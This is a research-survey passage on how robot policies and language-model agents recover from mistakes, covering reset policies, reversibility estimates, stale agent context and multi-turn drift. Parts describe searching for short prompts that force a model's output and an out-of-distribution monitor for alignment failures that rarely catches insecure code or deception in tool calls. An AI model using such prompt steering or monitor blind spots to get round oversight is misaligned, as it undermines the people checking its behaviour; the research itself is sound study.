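Li and colleagues used RoboRecover to compare two ways of helping π0.5. Reversion starts π0.5 30 steps before the recovery point, when less has gone wrong. Correction starts at the recovery point, but another network controls the robot for 30 steps before π0.5 takes over. That network learned from training scenarios in which π0.5 usually failed and another policy usually succeeded.

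In a second version of each test, π0.5 continued from the recovery point and received help only once a monitor detected a problem. The monitor was a vision-language model trained to recognise images taken after a deviation.

| Help given to π0.5 on LIBERO | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.4% |
| Correction | 71.2% |
| Reversion | 74.0% |
| Correction when the monitor detects a problem | 75.5% |
| Reversion when the monitor detects a problem | 77.0% |

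In a separate trial on 50 scenarios, a human operator who took control at the recovery point succeeded in 82%.

Going back helped much less in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. On three tasks, returning to the end of the previous stage raised π0's success from 39.7% to 45.7%, while their full method reached 64.0%. The difference between the two studies is probably due in part to how well each policy performs in normal runs. Li and colleagues' π0.5 succeeds in 94% of them, so it benefits from being put back near its usual path. A policy that fails most normal runs will mostly repeat the same mistake. The comparison between going back and Xiao and colleagues' full method also favours the full method, because only that version had trained on corrections.

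Reversion is also harder on a real robot than in a simulator. In a simulator, going back 30 steps also restores every object the robot has knocked over. A real robot would have to put those objects back itself, which is what policies that learn to reset their environment are trained to do.

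## What has learning without resets shown about irreversible states?

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, and the agent and its surroundings normally return to a starting state after each trial. This reset is automatic in a simulator, but with a real robot a person often has to put the objects back. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, note that ordinary training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, typically a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. They set a harder standard of one reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or a few hours to a few days.

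Frequent resets hide the difference between mistakes an agent can undo and those it can't. In the corridor, a learner that walks through the one-way door wastes only the rest of that trial if it is reset, but without resets it spends the rest of its training in cells 8 and 9. A fixed robot arm can always reopen a door it has closed, but it can't retrieve an object it has pushed out of reach.

Learning without resets is hard even when every step can be undone. A robot that practises closing a door must also learn to open it, or it can practise only once. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared training with and without resets in simulated worlds. On a salad-making task, agents trained with resets solved 12% of the test tasks, while agents trained without them solved none. The agents trained without resets often got stuck in corners of the map or in areas with nothing to collect.

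### Leave No Trace

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to do the resetting. The task policy earns the usual reward, and the reset policy earns reward for reaching states like those at the start of a trial, such as standing upright. Both learn at the same time:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function, Q_reset, scores that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the score estimates the probability that the agent could still get back afterwards.
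3. If the score is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
4. If there is no abort, the reset policy takes over after a fixed number of steps.
5. If the reset policy has failed N times in a row, the algorithm treats the state as irreversible and asks for a hard reset, which means that a person restores the scene.

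Steps 2 and 3 act as a safety filter whose fallback, the reset policy, is still learning. The filter permits only states from which the reset policy is predicted to return, so it estimates the set of states from which that policy can recover, not the set from which any policy could. The permitted region grows as the reset policy improves.

The test in step 5 can't prove that a state is irreversible, because the reset policy may fail N times either because there is no way back or because it hasn't learned the way yet. Suppose it succeeds half the time from some state, independently on each attempt. With N = 1, half of the visits to that state end in an unnecessary call for help, and with N = 4 about 6% do. But when there is no way back, N = 4 wastes four attempts instead of one.

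Eysenbach and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated arm that pushes a puck and can knock it out of the workspace. With N = 1, training needed 64% fewer hard resets than the usual method of resetting after every trial. With N = 4 it needed 2.5 times fewer again, or about 86% fewer in total, and the reward fell by less than a quarter. For a running robot on a cliff, the method used a tenth as many hard resets or fewer and also ended with a higher reward, probably because the ordinary learner spent much of its training at the bottom waiting for a reset. (These figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, which in most experiments was all of them.)

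In a small gridworld, raising the abort threshold, Q_min, from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. But too much caution can keep an agent from exploring at all, because an untrained reset policy can return from almost no states. When gridworld agents used several value networks and a high threshold, those that aborted when the lowest or the average estimate fell below the threshold never solved the task, but those that aborted only when every estimate fell below it did solve it.

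Early aborts have a more basic limit. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Their method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts as no worse than pushing a block out of reach. All their experiments were in simulation.

### Returning to the states in the demonstrations

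A reset policy can return the agent to states other than the starting state. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) introduced MEDAL, whose reset policy, called the backward policy, is trained to reach the states in a few demonstrations of the task. Some of these states are close to the goal and others are close to the start, so the task policy gets a mix of easy and hard attempts.

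They base this choice on a bound by Kakade and Langford. The bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best one grows with the largest value of

(how often the best policy visits a state) / (how often training starts there)

If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of trials begin, the ratio of these two percentages is 100. Starting trials from the states that the best policy visits keeps the ratio near 1. Because the best policy is not yet known, states from demonstrations serve as a substitute.

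MEDAL trains its backward policy with a classifier C, which learns to output 1 for states from the demonstrations and 0 for states the backward policy visits. The policy's reward is −log(1 − C(s)), which is 2.3 where C is 0.9 and 0.1 where C is 0.1. As the policy gets better at reaching demonstrated states, the two groups become harder for the classifier to separate. If the groups become identical, C is 0.5 everywhere.

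Reichlin and colleagues chose the same target for their gripper, but MEDAL's backward policy learns from the consequences of whole sequences of actions, so it can learn to go around an obstacle.

The table shows the average final score on three simulated tasks as a share of the maximum, over five training runs. The first five methods had a reset only once in several hundred thousand steps.

| Training method | Aim of the second policy | Mug on table | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
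|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy only | None | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Forward-backward | Starting states | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| R3L | Unfamiliar states | 96% | 54% | 0% |
| VaPRL | Starting points matched to the task policy's skill | 98% | 94% | 0% |
| MEDAL | Demonstrated states | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Frequent resets | None | 80% | 100% | 100% |

On the mug task, every method with a second policy did better than training with frequent resets. More varied starting states may explain this, because when Sharma and colleagues kept the resets but started trials from states that the best policy visits, performance on the same task rose by nearly 18%. The peg task differs because the robot can push the peg to places where it is hard to retrieve. MEDAL's 40% was a large improvement on zero but well below the 100% that frequent resets achieved.

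### One continuous trial

The agents discussed so far could practise the task many times. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied what they call single-life reinforcement learning, in which an agent has one long trial in an environment that has changed since training. This is closer to what a deployed robot faces. The agent keeps learning during the trial without being reset, and the trial ends when it completes the task or reaches 200,000 steps.

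Continuing ordinary training tends to fail once the agent leaves familiar states. The value function is inaccurate there and overestimates some states, which the agent then moves towards. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, nothing corrects the error, and the agent can drift indefinitely.

Their method, QWALE, adds a reward for reaching states that resemble earlier data. As in MEDAL, a classifier learns to tell earlier states from the ones the agent is visiting now. The agent receives a reward of −log(1 − q), where q is the estimated probability that its current state came from the earlier data. Much of that data may be mediocre, so QWALE weights each earlier example by exp(Q − b) when training the classifier. Q is the value the old value function gives the example, and b is the value of the agent's current state. The reward therefore favors familiar states, especially those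 near the goal. Chen and colleagues rescale Q to between 0 and 1, so the best example gets about 2.7 times the weight of the worst.

The table gives the number of successes in ten trials. The middle method rewards resemblance to earlier states without the weighting.

| What changed | Ordinary fine-tuning | Unweighted resemblance | QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug starts in a new place | 7 | 8 | 9 |
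| A strong wind blows the agent sideways | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Hurdles appear on a running track | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Two kitchen tasks need doing in a row | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The difference was clearest in the wind, where half of the QWALE trials finished within about 1,700 steps, while the fine-tuned agent usually drifted until time ran out. Encouraging the agent to explore unfamiliar states did not help. That version succeeded in 15 of the 40 trials, compared with 19 for ordinary fine-tuning and 35 for QWALE.

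Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. They even modified their simulated running robot, a two-legged "cheetah", so that it could get up, with difficulty, after landing on its back. Another experiment from the same year treated a similar cheetah's landing on its back as irreversible.

### Learning when to ask for help

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that learns to predict whether a state is reversible. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent could still return to where it started, and the agent asks for a reset when that probability falls below 0.5.

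A person has to label states as reversible or irreversible, but doesn't have to check every one. Once an agent enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, until someone intervenes. The person can therefore find the first irreversible state by binary search, checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about 15 checks for a run of 25,000 steps. In a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not leave, about 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states.

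The agent also learns to avoid these states. For every step in an irreversible state, it earns slightly less than the task's lowest possible reward, so entering one is always worse than staying out.

In two tasks, one with a mug and one with a peg that could fall out of reach, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets respectively, or about one per 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues report that PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods, including Leave No Trace. Leave No Trace requires an intervention when the agent has failed to return, whereas PAINT requires one only when it predicts that the agent won't be able to.

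The prediction can be wrong in either direction. In the maze, the classifier marked almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps exploration close to the route. But if someone pushed a deployed robot off its route, the same error would make it call for help unnecessarily. The opposite error can last longer, because a stuck agent that predicts it can get back doesn't ask for help, and labels arrive only with resets, so the classifier isn't corrected until then.

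PAINT also assumes that the best policy never needs to take an irreversible step. Without this assumption, someone would have to reset the scene after every success. Cutting a zip tie violates the assumption because the agent can't restore the tie, so PAINT would penalise a successful cut as a mistake. Likewise, a corridor agent whose errand lies in cell 9 would learn never to go through the door.

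### Estimating reversibility without labels

An agent can also estimate reversibility from its own history. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the order in which two states occur. If one state nearly always comes before the other, the step between them is probably irreversible, and if each comes first about half the time, it is probably reversible. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object in *Learning to Undo* that this estimate depends on how the agent behaves. If an agent always walks from cell 3 to cell 7 and stops, every step looks irreversible, even though the agent could have turned back at any point.

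Their own estimate is simpler. For each state and action, they keep a running average of how often the agent returned to that state within K steps, and they reduce the reward for actions with a low average. The average has the same weakness, because it measures how often the agent does return rather than whether it could return.

Sorstkins and colleagues report over 99.8% fewer falls in a gridworld with a cliff. But their method also returned the agent to its previous state whenever a move turned out much worse than expected, and their tests showed that this undo step was the critical component. A robot can't undo a move this way, although some software environments allow it.

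### Who resets the scene in 2026

Two systems from 2026 reduce the need for learned reset policies by using general-purpose AI models. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write the reset routine as a program. To reset a task in which a robot plugs a graphics card into a motherboard, the program locates the card and the slot, pulls the card out, checks the force on the gripper to confirm a firm hold, and carries the card to a parking position. The program also detects its own failures and retries. People give feedback while the agents develop the routine, which then stays fixed while the agents improve the task policy unattended.

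ENPIRE often resets the robot to the start of the hardest part of a task rather than the start of the whole task. It also limits where the arms can move and how hard the grippers can squeeze, so a bad insertion usually stalls the robot without breaking anything. These limits make more mistakes reversible, which training alone cannot do.

ENPIRE's agents reached 99% success on tasks including inserting pins and cutting zip ties. A run counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If eight attempts were independent, a 44% success rate on each would be enough to reach 99% overall. But the robot can adjust after each failure, so the attempts are not independent, and the 99% figure reflects recovery as well as precision.

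Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, avoid most resets by changing the task instead of the scene. They point out that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it is supposed to be learning. In their system, FIND, a vision-language model checks the table after each attempt to identify which of eight tasks are possible. The tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. FIND then favours tasks the robot often fails. For example, if two tasks are possible and the robot has recently succeeded at the first 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time, FIND picks the second about 86% of the time.

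Average success across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people had to restore the scene 30 times:

| Reason for the intervention | Times |
|---|---|
| Object dropped in an awkward position | 21 |
| Objects difficult to separate | 7 |
| Object out of the robot's reach | 2 |

Only the last two cases were clearly beyond what the arm could physically do. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the interventions to arrangements that the policy's training data covered poorly, such as a mug lying at an unusual angle. A better policy might have recovered from many of these arrangements, so most of them were probably outside the policy's own recovery set but inside the recoverable set.

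### The cost of practice

A robot that needs few human resets can still require a lot of time, movement or other human help. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded the time, joint movement and human help used in each attempt by a home-built robot arm. One policy placed a cube in a tray and another took it out, so each reset the scene for the other.

The experiment compared two rules over 51 minutes of robot time. Under the first, the robot kept trying and called a person only if the cube was out of reach. Under the second, it also called a person after two consecutive failures, a limit similar to the retry limit in Leave No Trace. Failed attempts took up 27% of the execution time under the first rule and 36% under the second. With only five sessions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

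The retry limit could help only a little because failures did not come in streaks. Placing succeeded about 60% of the time both directly after a failed placing (8 of 13 attempts) and overall (28 of 47). At that rate, two consecutive attempts would both fail about 16% of the time even if nothing was wrong with the scene, so two failures in a row are weak evidence that the robot is stuck.

Each success took 10.4 seconds of human time with the retry limit and 2.3 seconds without it. Most of the difference came from cubes knocked out of reach, including one repair that took 130 seconds. The retry limit itself accounted for only 0.8 seconds. The robot spent about a quarter of its time under both rules returning to its home position and checking the result.

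The placing policy worked when tested alone but failed all five attempts inside the practice loop. It failed because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, while every demonstration had begun from the home position. Moving the arm home between attempts fixed this. The arm had been in no danger and could have moved home at any time, but the policy had never learned to move it there.

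The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record fallback controllers, human resets and blocked actions alongside the learning. Without that record, a policy can appear to have learned to recover when a person or a fixed routine performed the recovery.

### From practice to deployment

A reset policy is a recovery policy trained on the learner's own mistakes. This gives it an advantage over a policy cloned from demonstrations, which rarely show corrections. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies trained with resets to a narrow range of starting states were more sensitive to perturbations than policies trained without resets. The benefit may come more from the variety of states than from the absence of resets. Telrandhe and Sharma describe OmniReset, a method that resets to as many different states as possible in simulation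 and produces policies that retry robustly on real robots.

The learner's mistakes in training expose it to only some of the situations it can meet after deployment. A person can shove a robot into a position its own actions would never have reached, or give it a payload it never carried in training. Its reset policy may then fail while Q_reset still predicts success, just as the braking car's dry-road values are wrong on a wet road.

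Estimates that are too low can also persist. If a corridor agent has learned to abort before the one-way door and someone later unlocks the door from the other side, the agent will keep aborting because it never takes the step that would show it can now return.

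## What would a safe set be for a language-model agent?

A language model continues the text it is given. A program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. At each turn, the model receives its context, which holds the task and a record of what has happened so far. It produces either a message or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as edit a file or search the web. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes this loop as the outermost of four nested dynamical systems. Inside it, the model builds each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

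### The context and the outside world

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a language-model agent as a combination of the interaction record, which the agent can read in full, and the contents of systems such as a booking database, which it can see only through tool calls.

The agent's context can differ from the actual state of its environment. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads in a shop's settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a customer asks about an order of 60, the agent still has the old threshold in its context and says the order doesn't qualify.

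To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. They first altered a fact in the documents, such as a date, and restored the original text as soon as an agent had read the altered version. The documents were then correct again, but the agent's context still contained the wrong fact. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

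| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Restored without notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Restored, with a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Restored, with a comparison of old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Restored, and the context repaired as well | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without a notice, the agents had no particular reason to reread the file, so the second row shows a lack of information more than bad reasoning. The third row is harder to excuse, because after a notice GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reread the file, but 6 of 22 when it didn't.

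The last row used a program called Concord, which tracks which file each passage in the context came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects or removes the passage, but it doesn't correct plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text. Having the new facts available may not be enough either. On *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which something an agent remembers is outdated, the best model scored 55.2%, and models often retrieved the new evidence without acting on it.

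Some coding agents let the user restore the files and the conversation separately. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the user restore either or both, and Cline offers a similar choice. Restoring only the files can leave the agent in the position shown in the second row of the table.

A safe set for such an agent would therefore contain pairs of a context and a state of the outside world. Suppose an agent has refunded a customer, but its context lists the refund as unpaid. The accounts are in order, yet the agent may be about to pay a second time. This pair is still in the safe set because the agent could check the accounts first and avoid the mistake, though it may not do so. The safe set depends mostly on the outside world, where payments and deletions happen, while the policy's own recovery set also depends heavily on the context.

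A robot arm can return to an earlier position, but a language model's context normally only grows. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) calls this property "shift-and-grow". After the agent corrects its record of the refund, the context contains both the mistake and the correction. The agent can't return to an earlier context unless someone deletes or condenses part of the text. Recovery therefore has to target a set of contexts, such as all those from which the agent would finish its task.

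### What a prompt can make a model produce

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) propose a way to treat different texts as the same state. They define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, even if the sentences share no words. The standard of equivalence has to come from human judgements. They define the state as the most recent text, up to the language model's length limit, so an old mistake eventually drops out.

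Soatto and colleagues distinguish reachability from controllability. A model can reach a sentence if it has any chance of producing it, however small. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes it produce that sentence almost certainly and within a limited time. They prove that a model is controllable if, with the rest of the context fixed, changing one particular token can produce every possible next token, and no two choices produce the same one. Real models are unlikely to meet this condition word by word, because many contexts largely determine the next word even when one earlier word changes. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable therefore depends on their assumption that a similar condition holds between meanings.

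They also restrict the analysis to meaningful text, defined as anything one could assemble from passages on the internet. They write that a model fed gibberish operates out of distribution, and that nobody can predict its reachable set. This restriction excludes the unfamiliar states that matter most for recovery.

Bhargava and colleagues allowed meaningless text too. They fixed a short passage, searched for a prompt to put in front of it, and checked whether the model's most likely next token became the one they wanted. The reachable set R_k(x₀) contains every output y that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce from the passage x₀. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of passages and target outputs if

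Pr{ y is not in R_k(x₀) } ≤ ε

The table gives the results for prompts of up to ten tokens. The first two rows apply to all three models tested, which had 7 to 40 billion parameters, and the third applies to Falcon-7b.

| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in a Wikipedia text | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought most likely | At least 85% |
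| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% |

Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. These shares are lower limits, because a better search might find prompts that this one missed.

They also proved a limit on what a prompt can make a single attention layer output. Attention layers are the components of a model that move information between tokens. The fixed passage alone would produce an output, part of which points away from the desired one. If the size of this part exceeds kγ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. The factor γ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the maximum size of the numbers that represent a prompt token. The limit exists because attention takes a weighted average over tokens, so a long passage dilutes a short prompt. If all tokens had equal weight, ten prompt tokens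 alongside 990 others would make up 1% of the average. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model, which stacks many such layers, and the experiments covered only one output token at a time.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, study whole replies over several turns of conversation. They score each reply on some property, such as formality from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into N bins. They then run many conversations with random requests and record which bins the replies land in. If a bin has a probability of at least p, the chance that m conversations all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. To find every such bin with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run at least N conversations and

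m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, this comes to 104 conversations. Using the result does not require knowing how the model works.

A bin belongs to the α-controllable set if at least a share 1 − α of opening contexts can reach it. To estimate this set, Cheng and colleagues sample k openings and keep only the bins that were reachable from all of them. They need

k ≥ log(εδ_C) / log(1 − α)

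where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ_C is the chance of having sampled too few openings. With α = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, k is 57. The estimates for all 57 openings have to be right at once, so each needs more conversations than before. With 180 per opening, or 10,260 in total, the overall confidence is about 90%.

In one experiment, three small models wrote stories of a requested formality. After each attempt, the model was told the requested formality and the formality of its story. When the first request contained no examples, none of the models could cover the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90% of openings, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Even with precise feedback, the replies didn't settle on the target and often overshot it. Larger Qwen models reached more of the scale, but one with 14 billion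 parameters still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random replies.

The guarantee applies only to the requests, openings and scoring method used in the sampling. It also doesn't cover bins with a probability below p, so rare failures can go undetected. With only two bins (safe and unsafe), someone would have to run about 36,900 conversations to have 95% confidence of finding an unsafe outcome that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

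All three treatments concern what an outsider can make a model produce. They treat whoever writes the prompt as the controller and the policy as the system under control, whereas in robotics the policy is the controller and the physical world is the system under control. An agent that goes wrong at step 40 of a task usually has nobody searching for the best prompt to correct it. It receives only the results of its own tool calls, so it may never recover even if the right ten tokens would have been enough. The sampling method of Cheng and colleagues could be adapted to estimate a policy's own recovery set. An experimenter would start the agent from disturbed contexts, supply only ordinary tool results, and count how often it got back on course.

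### What counts as familiar text?

Reichlin and colleagues could estimate how densely 120 demonstrations covered the space around a gripper. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, whose training data are vast and mostly undisclosed. Even if the data were public, searching them for an agent's exact context wouldn't help, because almost every long context is new. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^4,000 contexts of 1,000 tokens.

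The idea of a familiar input is clearest for a model with a narrow job. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a recipe. For general-purpose models, *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) lists several difficulties. Training happens in stages, so a text can be familiar from one stage and not from another, and the tasks are open-ended. Unfamiliar features can also combine, as when a medical question involves an unusual group of patients, a recent guideline and a new format. The model may then give a fluent but wrong answer with no outward sign of trouble.

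Researchers therefore use substitutes for the training data. Some measure how far a new input is from a chosen reference set of ordinary inputs. Others use the model's uncertainty, which tracks familiarity less closely because a model can be unsure about a familiar but hard question and confident about an unfamiliar one.

### Distance from a reference set

As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new text's activations are from the average of a reference set, relative to how much the reference activations vary in that direction. For a single number that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.

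*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this measure as an alarm for misbehaviour that a model's developers had not foreseen. It raised false alarms on harmless Swahili text 98.4% of the time. Adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the reference set cut that rate to 7.6%, while the alarm still caught a similar share of misbehaviour overall. Combining such distance measures with guard models, which are trained to recognise harmful text, improved the detection of unforeseen failures. But even the best methods caught very few cases of some kinds of failure, including insecure code and deception in tool calls.

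The Swahili result shows that the familiar set is easy to enlarge once someone has noticed the false alarms and checked that the new samples are harmless. The missed cases are probably harder to fix, because insecure code looks much like ordinary code, and moving the boundary far enough to exclude it would also exclude a lot of ordinary code.

### Uncertainty during a task

An agent's uncertainty would be most useful in the middle of a task, while there is still time to step in. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* with five open-weight models on three sets of difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. At each step they recorded the probabilities the model gave to its tokens and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

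The reported AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged more than 0.60, and at the 90% point all were still below 0.70. Disagreement between eight complete attempts at the same question was also informative, though usually less so than final confidence, and it can't give a warning before the attempts have finished.

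About 62% of runs failed. An alarm that went off if confidence was below 90 halfway through a run caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of its alarms were correct. It would go off in about 93 of 100 runs, including most of the successful ones. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of its alarms were correct.

Li and colleagues think confidence midway through a run is such a poor predictor of the final result because agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one detected change, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent with low confidence in its current search may drop it and succeed with the next one. Confidence began to track the final result only after the last change of direction.

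Web searches rarely change anything outside the context, so an agent loses little by abandoning one. On coding tasks, where commands alter files, the three models tested scored between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and changed direction less often. This fits the idea that confidence is more informative when mistakes are harder to undo, though the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

Customer-service tasks gave weaker results. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a company database. Token probabilities and stated confidence, averaged over whole conversations, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. One possible reason is that token probabilities describe only the agent's side of the conversation. In their formula, the total uncertainty of a run is

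U(start) + sum over turns of [ U(agent's action) + U(what comes back) ]

and the last term depends on the customer and the database.

Accurate confidence at each step wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome of a run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and correctly reports 90% confidence in each. The chance of a run without errors is 35% if the errors are independent and 90% if they always occur together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in real runs are linked. In its tests on four models with up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently predict better than a baseline that used only the step number.

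*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the interaction history as the state and measures how much several continuations sampled from the middle of a run disagree in meaning. If the agent has access to real accounts, someone would have to copy or simulate them before sampling, or any payments made in the continuations would be real.

Measures that use only the history can't detect changes that the history doesn't record. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, restoring the file didn't change the agent's context, so any score computed from the context alone would have stayed the same, even though the answer had matched the file before and contradicted it afterward. UNISafe had a similar limitation on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch.

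### Which parts of the picture exist

| Proposal | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Soatto and colleagues | A way to group contexts into states | Unfamiliar text, and evidence that real models meet the conditions |
| Bhargava and colleagues | The reachable set for one token | Longer outputs, tools and unaided behaviour |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reachable and controllable sets with a stated confidence | Rare outcomes, tools and unaided behaviour |
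| Activation distance | A boundary around familiar inputs | Whether an unfamiliar input is harmful, and what will follow it |
| Stated confidence | An estimate of whether the present policy will succeed | Accuracy before the end of the run |
| Disagreement between continuations | The range of things the policy might do next | Changes in the outside world that the context doesn't show |
| Concord | Agreement between the context and the files it tracks | Correction of conclusions the agent has already drawn |

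None of these proposals provides a value function like the braking car's. Stated confidence comes closest, but it concerns what this agent will do, not what a better one could do from the same point. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating the "intervention advantage", or how much stepping in now would change the outcome. An agent that has misread a file may be as likely to fail as one that has deleted the only copy of a file it needs, but stepping in can't help the agent that deleted its file, while the other may only need to read the file again.

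## Do language models recover when a conversation or a goal has drifted?

A language-model agent can drift without damaging anything outside its context. It may have guessed a user's requirements too early, or stopped pursuing its assigned goal, while it can still read the correct instructions. Recovery is then possible, and experimenters can measure how often models recover.

### One task, whole or in pieces

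Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and divided each into small pieces that together carried the same information. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the divided version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the figures one message at a time. The model replies after each message, and the conversation ends early if the model answers correctly.

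Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising, scores fell by an average of 39% when models received the instruction in pieces. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two of the models on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
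|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Models that were given all the pieces of a request again at the end of the conversation scored 14 to 18 points lower than models that were given them in a single message. Both had the same complete request, so the earlier conversation must still have been hurting performance.

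Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, which let them split the fall in scores into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the piecemeal conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

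This split depends partly on how the measures treat pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six kinds. If a model's successes on one instruction drop from ten in ten to six in ten, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The modest fall in aptitude therefore means that models could still solve most of the tasks in some runs. It doesn't show that a model can recover from a wrong guess, because the successful runs may not have included one.

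Laban and Hayashi trace many of the failures to models often proposing a complete answer before they have the facts, then relying on it too heavily when new facts arrive. Models also make assumptions in their long replies and may later confuse these with the user's requirements. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document a few sentences at a time, their scores did not fall, probably because new sentences rarely make the earlier translation wrong.

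### Results on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). The two newest models they tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, lost less than the others, but their scores still fell by 13.7 and 16.4 points, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated gradual disclosure from users correcting an earlier detail and from users moving on to a related task. The table gives GPT-5.5's success rates when each of these happened twice in a conversation.

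| What the user did | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated everything at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Revealed details gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Corrected earlier details | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switched to a related task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |

Gradual disclosure hardly affected arithmetic, though this test was milder than the original because the details came in only three messages. The size of the 19-point fall on search is uncertain because there were only 100 search questions, and GPT-5.5 did better (57%) when all three kinds of change occurred in the same conversation.

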